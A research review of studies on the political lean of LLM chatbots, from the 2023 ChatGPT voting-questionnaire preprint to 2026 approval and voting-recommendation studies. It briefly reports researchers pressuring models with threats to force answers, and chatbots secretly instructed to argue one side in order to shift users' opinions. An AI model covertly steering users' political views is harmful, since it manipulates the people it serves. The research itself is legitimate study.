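| Hartmann and colleagues, January 2023 | ChatGPT | Wahl-O-Mat, StemWijzer, Political Compass | Six, one and six runs | Parties' official positions; German voters | Left-libertarian, closest to the Greens |
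| Rozado, January 2023 | ChatGPT | 15 political tests | Mostly single runs | None | 14 left-leaning, one centrist |
| Van den Broek, February 2023 | ChatGPT | StemWijzer and a second test | No robustness tests | Parties' official positions | Closest to SP, Denk and D66 |
| Motoki and colleagues, August 2023 | text-davinci-003 | Political Compass | 100 rounds | The model's own personas | Correlation of 0.96 with Democrat, −0.12 with Republican |
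| Rutinowski and colleagues, January 2024 | ChatGPT | Political Compass, iSideWith | Repeated runs, 70 on iSideWith | None for the political tests | Left-libertarian and progressive |

Agreement between tests can rule out only errors they do not share. A coding mistake, an unusual run or an odd set of statements might explain one row of this table, but probably not all six. The German, Dutch and G7 questionnaires also make it unlikely that the lean is specific to American politics.

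However, five of the six tests used ChatGPT, and the other used a close relative. Because they repeatedly measure one company's product, they are useful for judging ChatGPT in early 2023 but provide little evidence about chatbots in general. Several also used the Political Compass Test. According to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, van den Broek took the Political Compass result from Rozado, so counting both means counting the same data twice.

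Every test also relied on fixed answers, so agreement between tests and repeated runs cannot remove an error caused by that format. Forcing a choice helps explain why ChatGPT took positions at all, but it is hard to see how the format alone would make those positions lean left. A habit of agreeing with statements would not do so, because ChatGPT still agreed more with left-leaning parties when Hartmann and colleagues negated every statement. Together, the tests are strong evidence that ChatGPT leaned left when made to choose, but weak evidence of how often users encountered that lean.

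*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used political conversations instead of multiple-choice questions, and had a panel of three AI models classify chatbots' replies as liberal or conservative. Most of the chatbots leaned liberal in this format too, with near-unanimous liberal framing on subjects such as racial equality and the environment. Grok was the exception, conservative on security and liberal on social justice. The chatbots tested were much newer than the ChatGPT of January 2023, and the judges were also AI models, but the result makes it less likely that the early findings came only from the multiple-choice format.

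## How later studies cite the paper and dispute its method

Researchers still cite the preprint, though no journal seems to have published it. They use it as evidence that ChatGPT leans left, as an early test of a chatbot with a voting advice application, and as an example of a method that needs improvement. For example, Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, credits Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte with the left-libertarian finding, lists their work among tests based on voting questionnaires, and adopts their use of principal component analysis to place chatbots on a map of politicians. But Barmettler argues that such questionnaires do not predict how a model would vote on a real law.

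### Brief citations, for and against

Studies that cite the preprint as evidence usually do so in one sentence and leave out its weaker results. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, repeat the preprint's claim that ChatGPT's political views stayed stable when the prompts changed in language, formality or order. They also cite it as a reason to expect chatbots to lean liberal. They do not mention that the Greens' lead over the Socialists disappeared in three of the five German reruns.

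The omission matters because they were studying stability. They gave seven models the same personality tests twice and argued that scores that change between tests cannot predict how a model will behave. Llama 3 and GPT-4o gave fairly consistent answers, while GPT-4 and Gemini were less consistent. By their own results, stability in one version of ChatGPT is weak evidence of stability in the next.

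In *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, Weber and colleagues count the preprint among earlier work that their results confirm, but also among tests that provided "no statistical significance". That complaint is inaccurate, since Hartmann and colleagues did report a significance test across the six German parties. The complaint that the early tests were small is fairer. Weber and colleagues ran the Political Compass Test 100 times on each model. On axes from −10 to 10, where negative scores are left and libertarian, GPT-3.5 averaged −6.59 on the economic axis and −6.07 on the social axis, while GPT-4 averaged −5.40 and −4.74.

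At least part of the difference between GPT-3.5's scores and GPT-4's milder ones could come from how emphatically each model answered rather than from its politics. Both models agreed with 37% of the statements, but GPT-3.5 chose a "strongly" option 31% of the time and GPT-4 only 3%.

### The spinning arrow

Röttger and colleagues examined the method far more closely in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. In February 2024 they searched three databases of research papers and found 12 that had used the Political Compass Test on a language model. Hartmann's was the earliest, although Rozado's blog post came before it. Ten used prompts meant to force a choice. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and eight did not report the settings that control how random a model's answers are.

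Only three of the 12 studies, including Hartmann's, checked robustness beyond repeating the same prompts. Röttger and colleagues credited Hartmann's paper for this but noted that ChatGPT looked much more centrist when the statements were negated. Some of ChatGPT's answers therefore depended on the wording, although negation had not weakened the left-leaning parties' lead on the German questionnaire.

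The researchers then ran four experiments of their own on up to ten models, including two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. First they gave the models the 62 statements with the usual four options but did not tell them to choose one. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave only one. In a sample of 100 invalid replies from all the models, 95 stressed that the model could not hold opinions, 63 argued both sides, and only six refused outright.

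Next they added pressure in steps, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 then gave valid answers at least 80% of the time, while GPT-4 almost never did. The Llama 2 models followed the simple instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned harm. So how a researcher forces the choice affects which models can be tested.

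In the third experiment, they kept one forced-choice prompt and changed only the opening question, for example from "your opinion" to "your view". In the fourth, they removed the answer options and asked the models to write a text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on the statement. GPT-4 classified these texts as agreeing or disagreeing, and matched human readers in at least 99% of the cases checked. The table shows the results for the two models that completed all four experiments.

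| Measure | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers when not forced | 1 of 62 | 47 of 62 |
| Two furthest positions across ten wordings (economic, social) | (−1.5, −1.9) and (−3.2, −4.4) | (−3.6, −5.2) and (−6.0, −3.5) |
| Statements with contradictory answers across ten wordings | 23 | 14 |
| Statements with contradictory answers across ten writing tasks | 13 | 10 |
| Statements on which most answers changed from "agree" to "disagree" in writing | 19 | 23 |

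Rewording the prompt moved both models' results by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Baum and Villasenor had warned in 2023 that ChatGPT sometimes answered the same question differently at different times.

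These results also show the limits of Weber's 100 repetitions, which measure how much the scores vary by chance when the prompt stays the same. That variation was small, with a standard deviation of 0.78 for GPT-3.5's economic score. In Röttger's experiment, new wording moved that score by 1.7 points and the social score by 2.5. More repetitions would make the average for one prompt more precise, but a different wording could still produce a different average.

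The experiments refute the idea that a model has a fixed position on the compass, but not the finding of a left-libertarian lean, because GPT-3.5 and Mistral both stayed in that quadrant under all ten wordings, as ChatGPT had in all six of Hartmann's runs.

The writing tasks raise more doubt about the "left" half of the label. Two-thirds of GPT-3.5's changed answers on economic statements moved to the right, while 85% of those on social statements moved towards the libertarian side. But whenever the majority answer changed, it went from agreement to disagreement, and in the 200 texts that people checked, the models disagreed with the statement 79% of the time. A tendency to disagree in essays could therefore explain some of the rightward movement. The writing prompts still demanded a clear stance, so this test did not show what the models would write without that demand.

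Röttger and colleagues tested only the Political Compass. They argue that its problems are typical of multiple-choice tests, which is plausible, but the Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer, unlike the Political Compass, accept "neutral" as an answer. Röttger and colleagues recommend making "local" claims, limited to the setting tested. By that standard, Hartmann's finding describes how ChatGPT answered political questionnaires in January 2023 when told to choose, and the phrase "political ideology" in the paper's title goes beyond the evidence.

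### Political lean without multiple choice

Researchers have generally still found a left lean when they used methods other than questionnaires, which suggests that the questionnaires alone don't produce it. According to Barmettler, Rozado had reported the lean using four kinds of measurement by 2025. Two larger studies have since examined the replies that models give to ordinary questions.

Aldahoul and colleagues, in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, used 1,019 political conversations that Americans had held with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in 2023. Three AI judges compared the original replies with new ones from five other companies' models. They rated 81% of the original replies neutral, 13% liberal and 6.5% conservative. GPT-4's replies were more evenly balanced than GPT-3.5's. All the newer models gave a larger share of liberal replies, up to 30% for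 Mistral Large 3.

The original replies come closest to a direct check on the preprint because they show what people received when they asked their own political questions. Liberal replies outnumbered conservative ones by about two to one, which matches the direction of Hartmann's finding, but most replies had no clear lean. These figures are approximate, and agreement between the judges was modest (0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The judges also saw all six replies side by side, so GPT's may have looked neutral partly because the others were more liberal.

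The same study provides evidence about where the lean comes from, a question Hartmann and colleagues could only raise. For three families of models, Aldahoul and colleagues compared the version trained only to predict text with the version later trained to be a helpful assistant. On American survey questions, the earlier versions were mostly near the political centre, while the assistant versions were all further left, close to people who call themselves strong Democrats. This suggests that the lean comes more from the later training than from the web text, although none of the three families was OpenAI's.

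They also tested whether such a lean affects users, a worry that motivated the preprint and much of its early reception. In a preregistered experiment, 1,523 Americans considered four policy proposals, some after a three-minute chat with a model. Models secretly told to argue for one side moved opinion towards it by 10.6 percentage points more than models that behaved naturally. The natural conversations had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the researchers could rule out the smallest effect they had considered meaningful. The experiment doesn't show what months of use might do, but it doesn't support the fear that an ordinary chatbot's lean quickly changes its users' opinions.

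In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) used people instead of AI judges. They cite Hartmann's paper among studies that relied mostly on multiple-choice tests, and object that nobody has shown why the middle of such a test should count as neutral. They define a neutral answer as one that gets as much approval as possible from both sides of an issue, and about equally from each.

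To measure this, they took 200 questions on 20 divisive American issues from Reddit posts, some neutral in tone and some heated. They collected eight answers to each question, and 7,434 people each rated four answers without knowing which model had written them. The scores below run from 0 (everyone strongly disapproves) to 1 (everyone strongly approves).

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
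|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |

GPT-5.4 had the largest gap of the five default models, at 0.12, less than half the 0.28 gap for an openly liberal answer. Its ordinary replies therefore leaned liberal but were far from one-sided. Conservatives' general distrust of AI probably doesn't explain the gap, because they approved of the two-sided answers almost as much as liberals did. The lean also varied by issue, and most of the default models pleased conservatives more than liberals on school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech.

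This is much better evidence about recent versions of ChatGPT than any test from 2023. However, it covers only American issues, and it measures approval, whereas Hartmann and colleagues measured agreement with a party's programme.

### Newer tests with voting questionnaires

Other researchers have continued to use voting advice applications. In *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Kurtulus and Kruspe repeated the main experiment of Hartmann's preprint with the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat, but did not cite the preprint. They gave the 38 statements to ChatGPT and DeepSeek in German and English, and to Grok in English only, with 100 runs per statement. They counted only exact matches with a party's position, so their percentages are not comparable with Hartmann's 72% for the Greens.

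| Party | ChatGPT, German | ChatGPT, English | DeepSeek, German | DeepSeek, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 84% | 58% | 63% | 39% |
| Social Democrats | 76% | 55% | 71% | 42% |
| Die Linke | 66% | 58% | 61% | 37% |
| CDU/CSU | 45% | 26% | 50% | 24% |
| FDP | 45% | 34% | 29% | 26% |
| AfD | 26% | 11% | 26% | 11% |

The pattern resembles the one in 2023. The three left-leaning parties led in every column and the AfD came last, but the top party changed with the model and the language. In English, ChatGPT matched the Greens and Die Linke equally. German prompts raised the scores of all six parties, most likely because the models gave fewer neutral answers, which exact matching penalises.

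The "ChatGPT" in this study was gpt-3.5-turbo, an old model that the researchers accessed through OpenAI's API. Its 84% match with the Greens therefore does not describe ChatGPT in 2025 or today.

Barmettler tested newer models and questioned whether the questionnaire result carries over to real decisions. He gave Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models' answers were closest to the left's and furthest from the right's, consistent with earlier studies. He then gave nine leading models official summaries of 48 national referendums and told them to vote yes or no. He left out one of the nine, Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it refused so often.

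The other eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more. Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious about specific changes to the law. Grok and Mistral fit this explanation especially well. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

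Memorised referendum results could also explain the move to the centre if centrist parties were usually on the winning side, because a model that copied the results would then match those parties' recommendations. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority on 47 of the 48 referendums, including 12 of the 13 closest, which is hard to do without knowing the results. Barmettler argues that memorisation could not explain the move. He found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, though for some models there were only eight such votes.

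The American study gives his broader argument some independent support. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models looked moderate when voting on real congressional bills, but all of them fell on the Democratic side when answering survey questions. So a model's left-leaning survey answers are a poor guide to how it will judge a particular law.

A model's answers to a political questionnaire may be a poor guide to the advice it gives voters. In a 2026 study described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, models from six families, including ChatGPT's, answered statements from Danish election questionnaires. All of them landed in the centre or to the left of it, near the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative. The researchers then asked chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters, whose views they had taken from real candidates' answers. The recommendations were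 biased, but not simply towards the left. The chatbots recommended the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance too often, and some never gave the Conservatives or Venstre, two established centre-right parties, as a first choice.

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) does not mention Hartmann's preprint, but it reports a result that the preprint would not lead readers to expect. The study gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. The data covered taxes and spending, immigration and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to the voter. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of them, while 15% had actually voted for it. A simple formula based on experts' ratings of the parties on the same three issues chose the AfD for about 19%. Gemini recommended Die Linke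 to under 2%, compared with 5% under the formula.

Gemini and the formula agreed for nearly 70% of the voters, and most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people the formula had matched with other right-leaning parties. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training data, or that Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. Neither explanation requires a preference for the AfD's policies, so a chatbot whose Wahl-O-Mat answers align with the Greens could still recommend the AfD to too many voters.
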